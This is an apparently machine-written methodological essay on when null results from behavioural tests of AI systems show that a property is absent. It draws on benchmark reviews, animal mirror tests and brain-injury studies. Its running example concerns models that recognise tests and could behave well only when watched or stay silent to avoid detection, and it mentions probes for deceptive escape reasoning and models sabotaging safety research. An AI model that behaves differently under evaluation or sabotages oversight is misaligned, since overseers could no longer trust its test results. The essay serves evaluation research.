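# Null results on human-legible behavioural tests of AI systems, and when they show that a property is absent

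## What does it mean to test a model for a property and find nothing?

In a behavioural test of an AI system, researchers give the system an input, record what it does, and infer whether it has a property they cannot observe directly. The property may be an ability such as multi-step arithmetic, a tendency such as agreeing with whatever the user believes, or an internal state, even something like feeling. Most of these tests are human-legible, meaning that a person can score them without special instruments by recognising a sign such as a right answer, an admission, or a sentence that sounds like distress. If the sign does not appear, or appears no more often in one condition than in another, the researchers have a null result. Some null results are good evidence that the property is absent, but others come from tests that could not have detected it even if it were present.

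Most of the AI systems tested this way are language models. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns them layer by layer into long lists of numbers called activations, and uses the last layer's activations to compute a probability for every possible next token. The surrounding software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A researcher can therefore measure the written answer, the probabilities or the activations, and a property may leave a trace in the activations that does not appear in the written answer.

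Suppose a safety team makes a table of three language models, Alder, Birch and Cedar. One column covers test recognition, the ability to tell a staged test from ordinary use. This matters because a model with that ability could behave well only while being tested. The team has written "no evidence of test recognition" for all three models, and the phrase is true of each. But one laboratory tested Alder with a method known to detect test recognition, another tested Birch with a method nobody had checked, and nobody tested Cedar at all.

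### From property to score

Alder's testers cannot directly observe whether the model recognises a test, so they rely on the text it writes. They assume that a model which recognises a staged conversation will often say so, and they treat a remark such as "this looks like an evaluation" as the behavioural signature, or sign, of test recognition. Their outcome variable, the quantity that a study records and draws its conclusion from, is the share of replies in which a human grader marks such a remark. They run 300 staged conversations, calculate this share, and use it to make a claim about Alder.

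*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, describes nearly the same chain and calls its parts phenomenon, task, metric and claim. Benchmarks are standard sets of test items with a scoring rule. In GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to the problems, and the metric is an exact match with the correct answer. The review uses "construct validity", a term from psychological testing, to mean how well the score supports a claim about the phenomenon.

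The chain can fail before anyone writes a prompt. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) distinguish the broad idea behind a measurement, the explicit definition researchers settle on, the instrument, and the numbers it yields, because disagreeing about a definition is different from disagreeing about how to count. In their example, a researcher defines text that demeans social groups through linguistic patterns, such as likening a group to animals or to a disease, and a colleague objects that the list leaves out common slurs. Under that definition, a page of slurs would score zero however carefully the annotators counted. Researchers studying test recognition must likewise decide whether a model that behaves differently under test, but never mentions tests, counts as recognising them. Bean and colleagues found that 78.2% of the benchmarks they reviewed defined the phenomenon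 they measured, but that 47.8% of those definitions were contested.

The step from property to sign is usually the weakest, since it rests on an assumption about how the property would show itself. Alder might recognise a staged conversation and say nothing, simply because nobody asked. A score can also follow some other property altogether. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings, on the reasoning that two benchmarks for the same thing should put the models in a similar order. The accuracy score of BBQ, a benchmark meant to measure social bias, ranked models more as reasoning benchmarks did than as other bias benchmarks did. Someone who reads a good score there as "no bias found" may be looking at a reasoning result, and Desai and colleagues note that this is often the only bias benchmark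 in recent commercial releases. (Rankings on safety benchmarks agree weakly in general, so part of the mismatch could also mean that "bias" covers several different things.)

A test can also find nothing because the recorded quantity misses the sign. If graders look only for the word "test", they will miss "this scenario seems contrived". Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of benchmarks relied at least partly on exact matching and that 21.1% demanded a specific output format, which can itself be difficult for a model to produce. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) studied eight models whose parameters anyone can download. Ferrara altered part of a model's internal computation, asked the model whether anything had changed, and compared its answers with those from sham runs that left the computation alone. One model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gave the same yes-or-no answer on every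 scorable trial, so its answers could not distinguish altered runs from sham runs. The confidence it attached to those answers did distinguish them, at 0.647 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Recording only the yes-or-no answers would therefore have produced a null result for this model.

The last step is to draw a claim from the score, and the usual mistake here is to treat a score from a small sample as precise. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Wallach and colleagues also argue that an instrument shown to be valid in one setting may not be valid in another, so validating a test on Alder does not automatically show that it is valid on Birch.

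### What a system can do and what it does

Linguists have long distinguished a property from its signs. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, Chomsky (1965) defined competence as "the speaker-hearer's knowledge of his language" and performance as "the actual use of language in concrete situations". Performance would match competence only in an idealised speaker with no memory limits, distractions or slips. Real speech contains many false starts and changes of plan, so a linguist has to infer the underlying system from imperfect data.

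In 2020, Firestone's *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* applied to machines the distinction between what a system knows and what it does. A native English speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" has failed to produce the right form but still knows it. A person who speaks only English and fails to understand a sentence of Mandarin lacks the knowledge. An observer who sees only the failure can't tell whether the knowledge is missing.

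Removing a suspected obstacle and testing again helps to interpret a null result. Firestone gives one example in which the competence then appeared and one in which it did not. Babies drop their toys as if they had no idea that things fall, but this may only reflect poor motor control. When psychologists instead had infants watch puppet shows in which objects either rested on a surface or floated unsupported, the infants stared measurably longer at the floating ones. They had expected the objects to fall, so toy-dropping was the wrong behaviour to judge them by. Chimpanzees raised around English speakers do not start to speak, but the reason might be their vocal tracts. So researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax. Firestone concludes that "we might feel safer" saying that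 chimpanzees lack the competence for language. The case supports little more than that, because the project removed only one obstacle, though a large one.

For language models, the possible obstacles are less familiar. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) lists prompt format, how text is split into tokens, context length, and constraints on the output. A model that hasn't been trained to follow instructions may be unable to answer a question in the required form but still assign a higher probability to the correct completion than to the wrong one.

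The same textbook shows how the evidence can go beyond written answers, using a classic test of whether someone can track another person's false belief. Someone moves Maxi's chocolate from a blue cupboard to a green one while he is away, and the model is asked where he will look for it. Researchers can score the model's answer. They can also train a small classifier to read from the activations where Maxi thinks the chocolate is, separately from where it really is. And they can change that encoded belief and see whether the answer changes with it, which is the strongest and rarest evidence of the three. Reading the belief from the activations does not by itself settle the matter, because information can be decodable even if the model doesn't use it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) compares this to recovering a word from the ripples that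 block letters make when thrown into a pond.

Researchers still can't dismiss every failure as a performance limit. Millière and Buckner warn that a supposed performance limit needs evidence of its own, or it becomes an ad hoc way of saving a favoured theory. If someone thinks Alder's replies lacked the remark because the instructions demanded short replies, they can lift the length limit and repeat the test. If the remark is still missing, the length limit doesn't explain its absence, and the case that Alder lacks the property is a little stronger.

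They also point out that the distinction applies to success, because a model can pass a test without the competence that passing would indicate in a person. In work by Kosinski that they discuss, GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-olds on false-belief stories, but performance dropped sharply when Ullman made small changes to such stories. Reading a property into a human-like answer is anthropomorphism, and it calls for different precautions, such as altering test items and checking for memorised ones. A null result can lead to the opposite mistake of dismissing a capacity because it does not show itself in a recognisably human way. Van Duijn and colleagues, following other authors, call this anthropocentric bias.

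### One phrase, three states of knowledge

Alder's cell in the table is a measured null, a null result from a test that researchers have shown can detect the property at a stated size or rate. Before testing Alder, the laboratory trained a copy of it to write one style of code in staged conversations and another in ordinary ones. The copy did so reliably, which showed that it could tell the two kinds of conversation apart, whether or not it ever said so. The laboratory then gave the copy the real test, and graders found a remark about being tested in 90 of 100 staged conversations and 2 of 100 ordinary ones. Alder made no such remarks in 300 staged conversations.

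A zero like that puts an upper bound on the rate of Alder's remarks. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent conversations is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives a bound of about $3/n$ when $n$ is fairly large, a shortcut called the rule of three. For 300 conversations, the bound is about 1%. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) applies the rule to an intervention on activations that had no successes in 13 held-out cases. The bound there is about 23%, and the paper adds that the null "does not prove impossibility".

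Alder made no remark about being tested in 300 staged conversations. When the same test was run on a copy known to recognise such conversations, it caught the copy 90 times in 100. It is reasonable to conclude that Alder probably lacks test recognition of the kind and strength that the copy had. The result doesn't show that Alder cannot recognise tests, because the graders could still miss an ability that is weaker or that never leads to a remark.

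Ferrara's study measured a null result. Pooled across the main trials, the models' yes-or-no reports separated altered from unaltered computation at 0.5007, where chance is 0.5. Failure to find a difference is weak evidence by itself, so the analysis also bounded the difference the data still allowed, at below 0.15 percentage points on the same scale. Most importantly, a copy of one of the models, with extra training in reporting such alterations, classified all 100 altered and all 100 sham trials correctly in the same procedure, so the test could evidently register the ability. A minor objection is that the trained copy derives from only one of the eight models, so the test's sensitivity (the probability of a positive result when the property is present) is an inference for the other seven.

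Birch's laboratory also ran 300 staged conversations and got zero, but it used a keyword search instead of graders and never tried the search on a model known to have the property. This is an uninformative null, meaning that the test's sensitivity is unknown or too low for the result to count against the property. Birch's result is weaker evidence than Alder's, even though the rule of three gives both the same 1%. Birch's 1% limits how often the search flags a reply, and nobody knows how that relates to test recognition. Birch's result can properly be reported only as a keyword search of unknown sensitivity flagging none of 300 replies.

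Researchers sometimes admit in print that they don't know how small an effect their test could have detected. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026) is a randomised study of whether the format of a written theory affects the program that a language model builds from it. The study had no positive control, which is a case with a known effect on which to try the test, so it could not establish the smallest effect its test could detect. The paper describes its main null result as one with two possible artefacts excluded, "not a demonstration of adequate sensitivity".

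An uninformative null can become informative later. If someone trained a copy of Birch to have the property, and the old keyword search flagged that copy 90 times in 100, the null from the existing 300 replies would become a measured null without any new conversations with Birch. If the search flagged the copy only 3 times in 100, the laboratory would know that finding zero in Birch's replies was very weak evidence that Birch lacked the property.

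Cedar is untested. The team found no study of it, so the accurate entry is "nobody has tested Cedar for test recognition". That entry gives a reader no reason to think Cedar more or less likely to have the property. A model can also be untested for one form of a property when it has a solid result for another. Alder's 300 conversations were all short chats, so it is untested for recognising a staged test during hours of work on a computer. Ferrara also ran a condition in which models had to report, without being asked, that something was wrong, but it produced no complete pair of altered and sham runs to compare. For practical purposes, that form of the ability remains untested in the same eight models whose prompted answers gave a tight null.

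## Why are models scored by signs that people recognise?

Alder's testers counted remarks about being tested because nobody can measure test recognition directly. The same is true of most things that people want to know about a language model. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes every capability of such a model as a construct, the social scientist's term for a theoretical quantity that cannot be measured directly. Researchers can only look for behaviour that the construct ought to produce and check one indicator against another, as Desai and colleagues did when they compared rankings across benchmarks.

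Psychologists faced this difficulty long before language models existed, so AI researchers could borrow their tests. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, points out that the cognitive sciences have spent over a century working out how to test people and other animals, and that AI researchers have already adapted some of their tasks. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, call experimental psychology probably the most suitable existing approach, though most of their paper is about its hazards. Developers have also given models human exams, such as the American bar exam. People tend to interpret a model's score on such tests as they would a person's. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025) notes, for example, that when a model scores well on multiple-choice medical questions,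 people may conclude that it has a doctor's expertise.

Written answers are also convenient because a tester can score them without access to the model's activations. Bean and colleagues note that multiple-choice answers are easy to score but rarely resemble real use, while free text is more realistic but harder and more expensive to evaluate. When an answer key isn't enough, a person or another model has to judge the text. Of the benchmarks in their review, 17.1% used a language model for at least part of the scoring, and 13.0% used human ratings.

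### How 445 benchmarks were built

The review by Bean and colleagues gives the best available picture of how carefully benchmark designers make these choices. It began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model, GPT-4o mini, screened out those that did not fit the criteria. Experts read the remaining 522 and kept 445. The 29 reviewers answered a fixed set of questions about what each benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring and its designers' claims about it. Some questions called for judgement, and when two reviewers independently coded the same 46 articles, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Small differences between the percentages therefore don't mean much.

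Only 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 40.7% relied at least partly on invented ones, such as reading a fictional conversation and answering questions about what each speaker believes. A model can fail such a task for reasons that would not arise in ordinary use. 61.2% of the benchmarks defined their target as a combination of abilities, so a low score doesn't show which ability was missing. Only 32.4% of the articles compared the results with a human baseline.

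Bean and colleagues recommend that test designers define the phenomenon, measure only that phenomenon, choose representative items, acknowledge the limits of reused data, check whether models have met the items in training, compare models statistically, analyse errors, and justify the claim to validity. The advice to measure only the phenomenon is especially useful for interpreting failures. If a reasoning test also requires knowledge of the world, its designers should test that knowledge separately and adjust the scores. Analysing errors can also help. The review cites Phuong and colleagues, who ran the same tasks repeatedly and found that the highest scores came from answers the models were unlikely to give. The models could do the tasks, but a tester who ran each one once would probably have recorded a failure.

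The review covers only conference papers, so it leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and this omission matters for safety testing.

### Evidence that other people will believe

Another advantage of visible behaviour is that many people can understand it. In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued that evidence of misalignment (a model's having aims its developers did not intend) will probably have to rest on such behaviour if it is to make a company withdraw a model or spend much more on safety. He considers an extra component trained to report a model's predictions honestly. It might report that a proposed action would have very bad consequences that are unlikely to be an accident, when nobody can see how the action would cause them, even after an explanation. Greenblatt doubts that this would persuade decision-makers, however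 good the theory and experiments behind the method. He has the same doubt about a probe, a small classifier trained on activations, that signals deceptive reasoning when the model gets a fake chance to escape.

He still thinks internal evidence can help researchers find inputs on which a model misbehaves, and can support one interpretation of behaviour they have already seen. For example, if a model sabotaged some safety research, examining its internal computation might show whether misaligned aims motivated the sabotage. He also allows that evidence of malign internal reasoning might be convincing if that reasoning predicted the model's later behaviour.

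In the comments, one reader thought Greenblatt's conclusion was probably right but poorly argued, and suggested looking at how governments came to act on tobacco and ozone-damaging gases. Greenblatt agreed that he should have spelled the argument out. The same reader added that evidence can fail to convince the public and still be useful to anyone who wants correct beliefs, and Greenblatt replied that he had already said so. Another reader compared probes to EEG recordings of the brain. Doctors sometimes act on these when a patient has no outward symptoms, because certain patterns have proved to be early warnings. People might come to trust a probe in the same way if it had matched visible misbehaviour in many earlier models. Someone else wanted a stricter standard than text, since sceptics will wait until a model does something dangerous.

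The EEG comparison is a good reply, but it concedes part of the point, because people's trust in the probe would rest on behaviour they had been able to see. None of this makes a missing sign better evidence that a property is absent. Greenblatt's argument is about what will convince people once a sign has appeared, and he is worried about a misaligned model that testers have failed to catch misbehaving.

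### Why a good human test can fail elsewhere

A borrowed test also depends on assumptions about whoever takes it. Burden imagines giving a dog a well-validated human intelligence test. The dog would score nothing, partly because it can't read or write, although dogs clearly have some intelligence. The test is valid for people but lacks external validity, meaning that conclusions drawn from it do not carry over to dogs.

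The same problem can make a score misleadingly high. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, the test-taker sees a three-by-three grid of symbols with one missing and picks the symbol that completes the pattern. People who do this well also tend to have high fluid intelligence, the ability to handle unfamiliar problems. But computer programs were beating most people at these puzzles in the 1990s, after their designers had put a lot of work into translating the puzzles into a suitable form. A program could conceivably solve every matrix and do nothing else. Burden argues that the link between the puzzles and fluid intelligence holds among humans, probably because they share a cognitive architecture and an evolutionary history.

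Some tests rely on a behaviour that the new subject doesn't have. Newly hatched chicks imprint on an object and follow it, and Chiandetti and Vallortigara used this to show that chicks expect an object to still exist when it is out of sight. An AI system does not imprint, so it would not follow the object whether or not it understood that hidden objects still exist.

Researchers have argued for much longer about null results on the mirror test, which the psychologist Gordon Gallup introduced in 1970. An experimenter anaesthetises an animal, marks it somewhere it can see only in a mirror, and watches how it behaves in front of a mirror after it wakes. An animal that touches the mark on its own body passes, and many researchers take this as a sign of self-awareness. Chimpanzees passed, but most other species tested have failed, and researchers have often concluded that those animals do not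 recognise themselves.

An animal can recognise itself in a mirror and still fail the mark test. According to *Cleaner fish recognize self in a mirror via self-face recognition like humans*, it must also notice the mark, want to touch it, and try to do so, and different species fail at different steps. *On the mirror test and the evolutionary origin of self-awareness in vertebrates* (Kohda, Sogawa and Bshary, 2025) gives several examples. Gorillas usually avoid looking one another in the face, which may be why they failed in many studies while Koko, a gorilla raised by humans, passed. Dogs take little interest in their reflection but pass a version of the test based on smell. Even among great apes, elephants and magpies, only about 30% to 40% of individuals pass, and it would be strange to conclude that the others have no sense of self. *Investigating Behavioral Responses to Mirrors and the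 Mark Test* cites a study in which only two of 82 children in rural Kenya passed or showed any orientation towards the mark, possibly because of cultural differences or less early experience with mirrors.

An experiment with cleaner wrasse, small fish that eat parasites off other fish, showed that the choice of mark can change the result. Kohda, Sogawa and colleagues (2022), in *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish*, injected a brown spot resembling a parasite into the throats of 14 fish. All 14 scraped their throats when they had a mirror, and none did so without one. Six of these fish also received blue and green marks at other times, and none scraped at those. If the researchers had used only blue and green, the result would have looked like a clear failure of self-recognition.

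Critics doubt that the fish recognise themselves. *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness*, a commentary on an earlier experiment, finds that calling their behaviour self-inspection requires a generous reading. Others suspected that the fish could feel the mark. To check this, Kohda and colleagues placed the mark deeper in six new fish. These fish scraped with or without a mirror, so if the other fish had felt their marks, they would have scraped in the tests without a mirror too. Another result fits self-recognition less well, because five of nine fish with no previous experience of mirrors also scraped within two hours, before they might be expected to have learned what a mirror shows. The comparison of colours is informative whether or not the fish recognise themselves. The same six fish took the test with each colour, so whatever self-recognition they had can't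 explain why they responded only to brown.

Some failures on the mirror test are better evidence that an animal lacks self-recognition. Researchers marked marmosets with chocolate cream, a food they love, after the animals had learned to use a mirror to find hidden food. The marmosets tried to eat the chocolate off the reflection. They had evidently noticed the mark and wanted it, which rules out two common explanations for failure. In their 2025 review, Kohda and colleagues accept that marmosets probably do not recognise their own faces, with the reservation that nobody had first taught the animals to eat chocolate from visible parts of their own bodies.

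### Two ways to underrate a model

Millière and Rathkopf apply this lesson to language models. They use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a model's failure on a test of some ability always shows that it lacks the ability. The assumption ignores auxiliary factors, such as an animal's motivation in the mirror test, that affect the result but are not part of the ability being tested.

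Some of these factors are task demands, such as the form in which a model must answer. Unequal preparation can be another. Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models at matching verbs to subjects across deeply nested clauses. Lampinen then noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. With a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

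A model may also fail because it can't compute enough before answering. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps first, and the same model can fail a problem when limited to a short piece of writing but solve it when allowed to write more. Geiping and colleagues built a model that instead repeats an internal step as often as the tester chooses. In one problem, someone making lamps by putting glow sticks in jars had to get larger jars because something was too big, and the model had to fill in what that was. After a few repetitions it favoured "jars", and after more it favoured "glow sticks", which is correct. Other failures come from interference within the model. Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on modular addition, which wraps round like the hours on a clock. The network developed a general method for these sums while the answers it had memorised still made it perform worse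 on new ones.

It can be hard to say whether a demand is auxiliary. Webb and colleagues found that models matched people on puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell repeated the exercise with a shuffled alphabet, saw performance drop, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version required counting positions in the alphabet, which the models could not do reliably without running code. Millière and Rathkopf suggest asking whether the failure arises in the parts of the system that produce its successes or elsewhere. This criterion is reasonable, but the most direct way to apply it is to look inside the model, so the original behavioural result is not enough to settle the dispute.

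Their second bias, mechanistic chauvinism, is the tendency to deny that a model is competent merely because it solves a problem differently from a person. Someone with this bias can see a model pass a test and still report that the ability is absent. A network that has learned a general procedure for addition is competent even if no human adds that way, whereas one that has memorised a huge table of sums is not, since it would fail on new ones.

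Humans are the only undisputed example of thinking with language, and models learn from human text, which is a reason to measure models against human cognition. Millière and Rathkopf agree that research has to start there, but they object to making similarity to humans a requirement. If the definition of an ability includes the way human brains implement it, no model could ever have it, and there would be nothing to test.

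### The case for strict standards

Strict human standards do protect people from reading too much into a machine's behaviour. People formed attachments to ELIZA, a simple chatbot of the 1960s, even though they knew it was a program. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that tests of machine understanding need extra care because people are so quick to see meaning in what a machine writes. In their view, a system trained only on text has no access to what words refer to, and a sufficiently sensitive test would expose this. Gary Marcus similarly objected to claims that a program playing the video game Breakout had realised that the best tactic was to tunnel through the wall. Small changes to such games often showed that programs of this kind had learned something much more superficial. Psychologists have a similar rule, Morgan's canon, which says that one should not credit an animal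 with a higher ability until simpler explanations have been ruled out.

Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, reads these critics as following a general rule that behaviour is no evidence of a cognitive ability unless some theoretical feature makes it relevant. For Bender and Koller, that feature would be symbol grounding, a connection between words and the things they stand for.

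Rushing first disposes of a cruder rule, on which success never counts in favour of an ability while failure always counts against it. Write $H$ for the hypothesis that the system has the ability, $E$ for success on the test and $\neg E$ for failure. Then

$$P(H) = P(H\mid E)\,P(E) + P(H\mid \neg E)\,P(\neg E).$$

Anyone who treats a failed test as evidence that a model lacks an ability must also treat a pass as at least some evidence that the model has it. The probability that the model has the ability, as judged before the test, is a weighted average of the probabilities after a pass and after a failure, so if a failure would lower it, a pass must raise it.

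The more careful rule is harder to refute. Let $A$ mean that the theoretical feature is present. Rushing states the rule as four conditions:

- $P(H\mid E) = P(H)$: success alone is no evidence of the ability.
- $P(H\mid E, A) > P(H\mid A)$: success is evidence of the ability when the feature is present.
- $P(H\mid \neg E, \neg A) < P(H\mid \neg A)$: failure is evidence against the ability when the feature is absent.
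- $P(H\mid E, A) > P(H\mid E)$: after a success, learning that the feature is present makes the ability more likely.

Together they imply that $P(A\mid \neg E) > P(A\mid E)$, so a system that fails the test is more likely to have the feature than one that passes. Suppose the ability has a probability of 0.9 after success with the feature, 0.3 after success without it, 0.6 after failure with it and 0.1 after failure without it. By the first condition, the overall probability of the ability must be the same after success and failure, say 0.4. For both averages to equal 0.4, the feature must have a probability of about 0.17 after success and 0.6 after failure. In general, success raises the probability of the ability both with and without the feature, so its effect can be cancelled only if the feature is rarer among successes. Rushing gives the example of a rubbish bin that becomes more likely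 to have symbol grounding when it fails to answer a question.

A defender could retreat to saying that success is very weak evidence. If it raises the probability of the ability by a small amount $\varepsilon$, then

$$P(H\mid E) - P(H\mid \neg E) = \frac{\varepsilon}{P(\neg E)}.$$

If the right-hand side is close to zero, the probability is again nearly the same after success as after failure, and the absurd result follows in most cases. The right-hand side can be large only if failure is very rare. Rushing takes this to mean that sophisticated behaviour would have to be common in the world, which he finds implausible.

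That last step is less convincing for language models than for rubbish bins. A critic might well expect almost any model trained on vast amounts of human text to answer ordinary questions fluently, whether or not it understands them. That critic could consistently treat a fluent answer as weak evidence of understanding and a failure as strong evidence against it. But this reasoning works only for tests that nearly every model passes, so it does not justify dismissing success on a difficult test while counting failure on it heavily.

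The proof also counts against the critics' rule, although they did not state it in terms of probabilities. Rushing treats Ellie Pavlick's caution as a milder form of that rule. Pavlick says that until researchers understand the mechanisms, neither successes nor failures reveal much about whether models resemble human minds, a position that at least treats both kinds of result alike. Rushing proposes asking how a system would produce the behaviour under each plausible account of how it works, weighing the result accordingly, and revising those accounts when the behaviour is surprising.

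## How much does a null result count against the property?

A null result is evidence against a property only if a system with the property would probably have given a different result. How strong that evidence is depends on the test's sensitivity, $s$, and its false-positive rate, $f$. A system that has the property still gives a null with probability $1-s$, and a system that lacks it gives one with probability $1-f$. The likelihood ratio of a null is therefore

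$$\frac{P(\text{null}\mid H)}{P(\text{null}\mid \neg H)}=\frac{1-s}{1-f},$$

where $H$ is the hypothesis that the system has the property.

Bayes's theorem turns this ratio into a change of belief. It gives $P(H\mid \text{null})$ as $P(\text{null}\mid H)\,P(H)/P(\text{null})$, and it gives the probability of $\neg H$ in the same form. Dividing one by the other cancels $P(\text{null})$ and leaves

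$$\frac{P(H\mid \text{null})}{P(\neg H\mid \text{null})}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)}\times\frac{1-s}{1-f}.$$

The fractions in $H$ and $\neg H$ are odds, so the rule is to multiply the odds before the test by the likelihood ratio. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has some ability, which means odds of 1, and the test never gives false positives. A null then has these effects:

| Sensitivity | Likelihood ratio of a null | Probability of the ability after a null |
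|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.05 | 5% |
| 38% | 0.62 | 38% |
| 0% | 1 | 50% |

(The two 38% figures in the middle row are a coincidence.) Someone who began 90% confident that the property was present would end at 31% after a null from the most sensitive of these tests, but at 85% after a null from the test with 38% sensitivity. People who start with different levels of confidence can still agree on the ratio, so the ratio is the useful figure for a study to report.

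False positives make little difference here as long as they are rare. If $f$ were 5%, the last column would read 5%, 39% and 51%. They matter a great deal when they are common. A test that flags 90% of models with the ability and 90% of those without it has high sensitivity, but its likelihood ratio is 1, so a null result doesn't change the probability that a model has the ability.

### Patients who follow commands without moving

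The 38% comes from a study of people with severe brain injuries. Doctors usually test whether such a patient can follow commands by giving a command and watching for a response, so a patient who understands but cannot move will fail. *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) therefore combined this bedside examination with brain recordings in 353 adults at six centres. It used functional MRI, which tracks blood flow in the brain, or EEG, which records electrical activity through the scalp, or both. During the recording, staff gave patients tasks such as imagining that they were playing tennis or opening and closing a hand. According to Rockefeller University's *Many people with severe brain injuries are far more cognitively aware*, patients had to keep each task up for 15 to 30 seconds, rest for as long, and start again.

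Of the 241 patients who showed no visible response to commands, 60 (25%) responded on the brain measures. Those 60 could follow a command despite their null result at the bedside.

The brain measures missed many people too. Another 112 patients responded visibly to commands, so there was little doubt that they could follow them, but only 43 (38%) responded on the brain measures. That makes 38% a rough estimate of the measures' sensitivity.

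Bodien and colleagues think the brain tasks may demand more attention, memory and persistence than following a single command at the bedside. They also note that patients' responsiveness fluctuates. The centres had set strict thresholds to avoid false positives, even though this meant missing real responses. Even in earlier studies of 5 to 16 healthy volunteers, the methods detected responses in only 70% to 100% of participants.

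Nobody knows whether the 38% sensitivity also holds for patients who don't respond visibly, and a rough calculation (not one from the study) shows how much the weight of a null result depends on it. It assumes no false positives. If the brain tests caught 38% of the unresponsive patients who could follow commands, and those they caught made up 25% of all unresponsive patients, then about 65% of unresponsive patients could follow commands. That would include about 53% of the 181 patients with a null on both the bedside and the brain tests. If the sensitivity was 70%, the bottom of the range for healthy volunteers, the figure for the same 181 patients drops to about 14%.

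The study doesn't show which figure is closer. The centres used different tasks and analyses and recruited different kinds of patients. The share of visibly unresponsive patients who responded on the brain measures ranged from 2% at one centre to 45% at another.

### What zero out of n limits

The rule of three, which put Alder's rate of remarks below about 1%, is an approximation. The exact bound is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, which for large $n$ is close to $-\ln(0.05)/n$, or $2.996/n$. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who report no complications, provided they have operated on more than 30 patients. With fewer trials, the exact formula is better. For the 13 cases in *Knowledge After Collapse*, it gives 21% instead of 23%.

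This bound means that if the true rate were any higher than $3/n$, a run of $n$ trials with no events would happen less than 5% of the time. That is different from a 95% probability that the true rate is below $3/n$, because a probability for the rate also depends on what one believed about it beforehand. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends stating those beliefs openly, and warns that using the upper bound as a cautious estimate can lead to bad decisions later. For example, a hospital might be choosing between an old operation that kills 2% of patients and a new one that has killed none of 30. The bound for the new operation is about 10%. If the hospital treats that as the death rate, it will reject the new operation merely because few people have had it.

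The bound also depends on how well the researchers detect events. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for reviewers of medical studies, suggests asking how thoroughly the researchers looked when a study reports zero events, and how many patients they followed and for how long. The rule of three accounts only for the number of patients. If a doctor never asks about headaches and records none in 3,000 patients, the rule gives an upper limit of 0.1%, but this is a limit on how often patients mention headaches without being asked.

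The rule puts an upper bound on how often the sign appears, but it does not give the probability that the property is present. If Alder can recognise a test but never remarks on it, its true rate of remarks is zero. A million conversations without a remark would lower the bound to three in a million, and Alder would still be able to recognise a test.

### When more trials stop helping

Silent conversations are not necessarily independent evidence that Alder lacks the ability. Alder's trained copy made no remark in 10% of staged conversations and in 98% of ordinary ones, where there was no test to remark on. One silent conversation therefore has a likelihood ratio of about $0.10/0.98$, or roughly 0.1. Raising that ratio to the 300th power gives about $10^{-297}$, and nobody should be that sure of anything about a language model. The calculation assumes that if Alder had the ability, it would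 have an independent 90% chance of showing it in each conversation. But if Alder had learned during training not to comment on tests, it would have stayed silent in all 300 conversations for the same reason.

A simple model, invented here for illustration and not fitted to any data, shows what follows. Suppose that a system with the property never produces the sign with probability $u$. Otherwise it produces the sign with probability $q$ on each independent trial. The chance of at least one sign in $n$ trials is then

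$$s=(1-u)\left(1-(1-q)^n\right).$$

With no false positives, the likelihood ratio of a null is

$$1-s = u+(1-u)(1-q)^n.$$

More trials shrink the last term towards zero, but they do nothing to $u$, so the ratio can never fall below $u$. With $u=0.3$ and $q=0.05$, and starting from a 50% probability, the results are:

| Trials without a sign | Upper bound on the rate of the sign | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the property |
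|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 0.72 | 42% |
| 100 | 3% | 0.304 | 23.3% |
| 400 | 0.75% | 0.300 | 23.1% |

Going from 100 trials to 400 cuts the upper bound on the behaviour's rate to a quarter of its value but barely changes the probability that the system has the property. A report that gave only the bound would make the larger study look much more convincing than it is.

Adding a different kind of test can lower the probability further when more trials of the first test can't. If the second test also had a 30% chance of missing the property however many trials were run, but for unrelated reasons, nulls on both would have a combined likelihood ratio of about 0.09 and bring the probability down to 8%. If both tests relied on the model's willingness to talk about being tested, the ratio might stay near 0.3. In the brain-injury study, Bodien and colleagues found more hidden responses among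 patients who had both functional MRI and EEG, which gives some support for combining methods.

The value of $u$ is hard to determine, because one trained copy that mentions tests can't show how many other models with the ability would not mention them.

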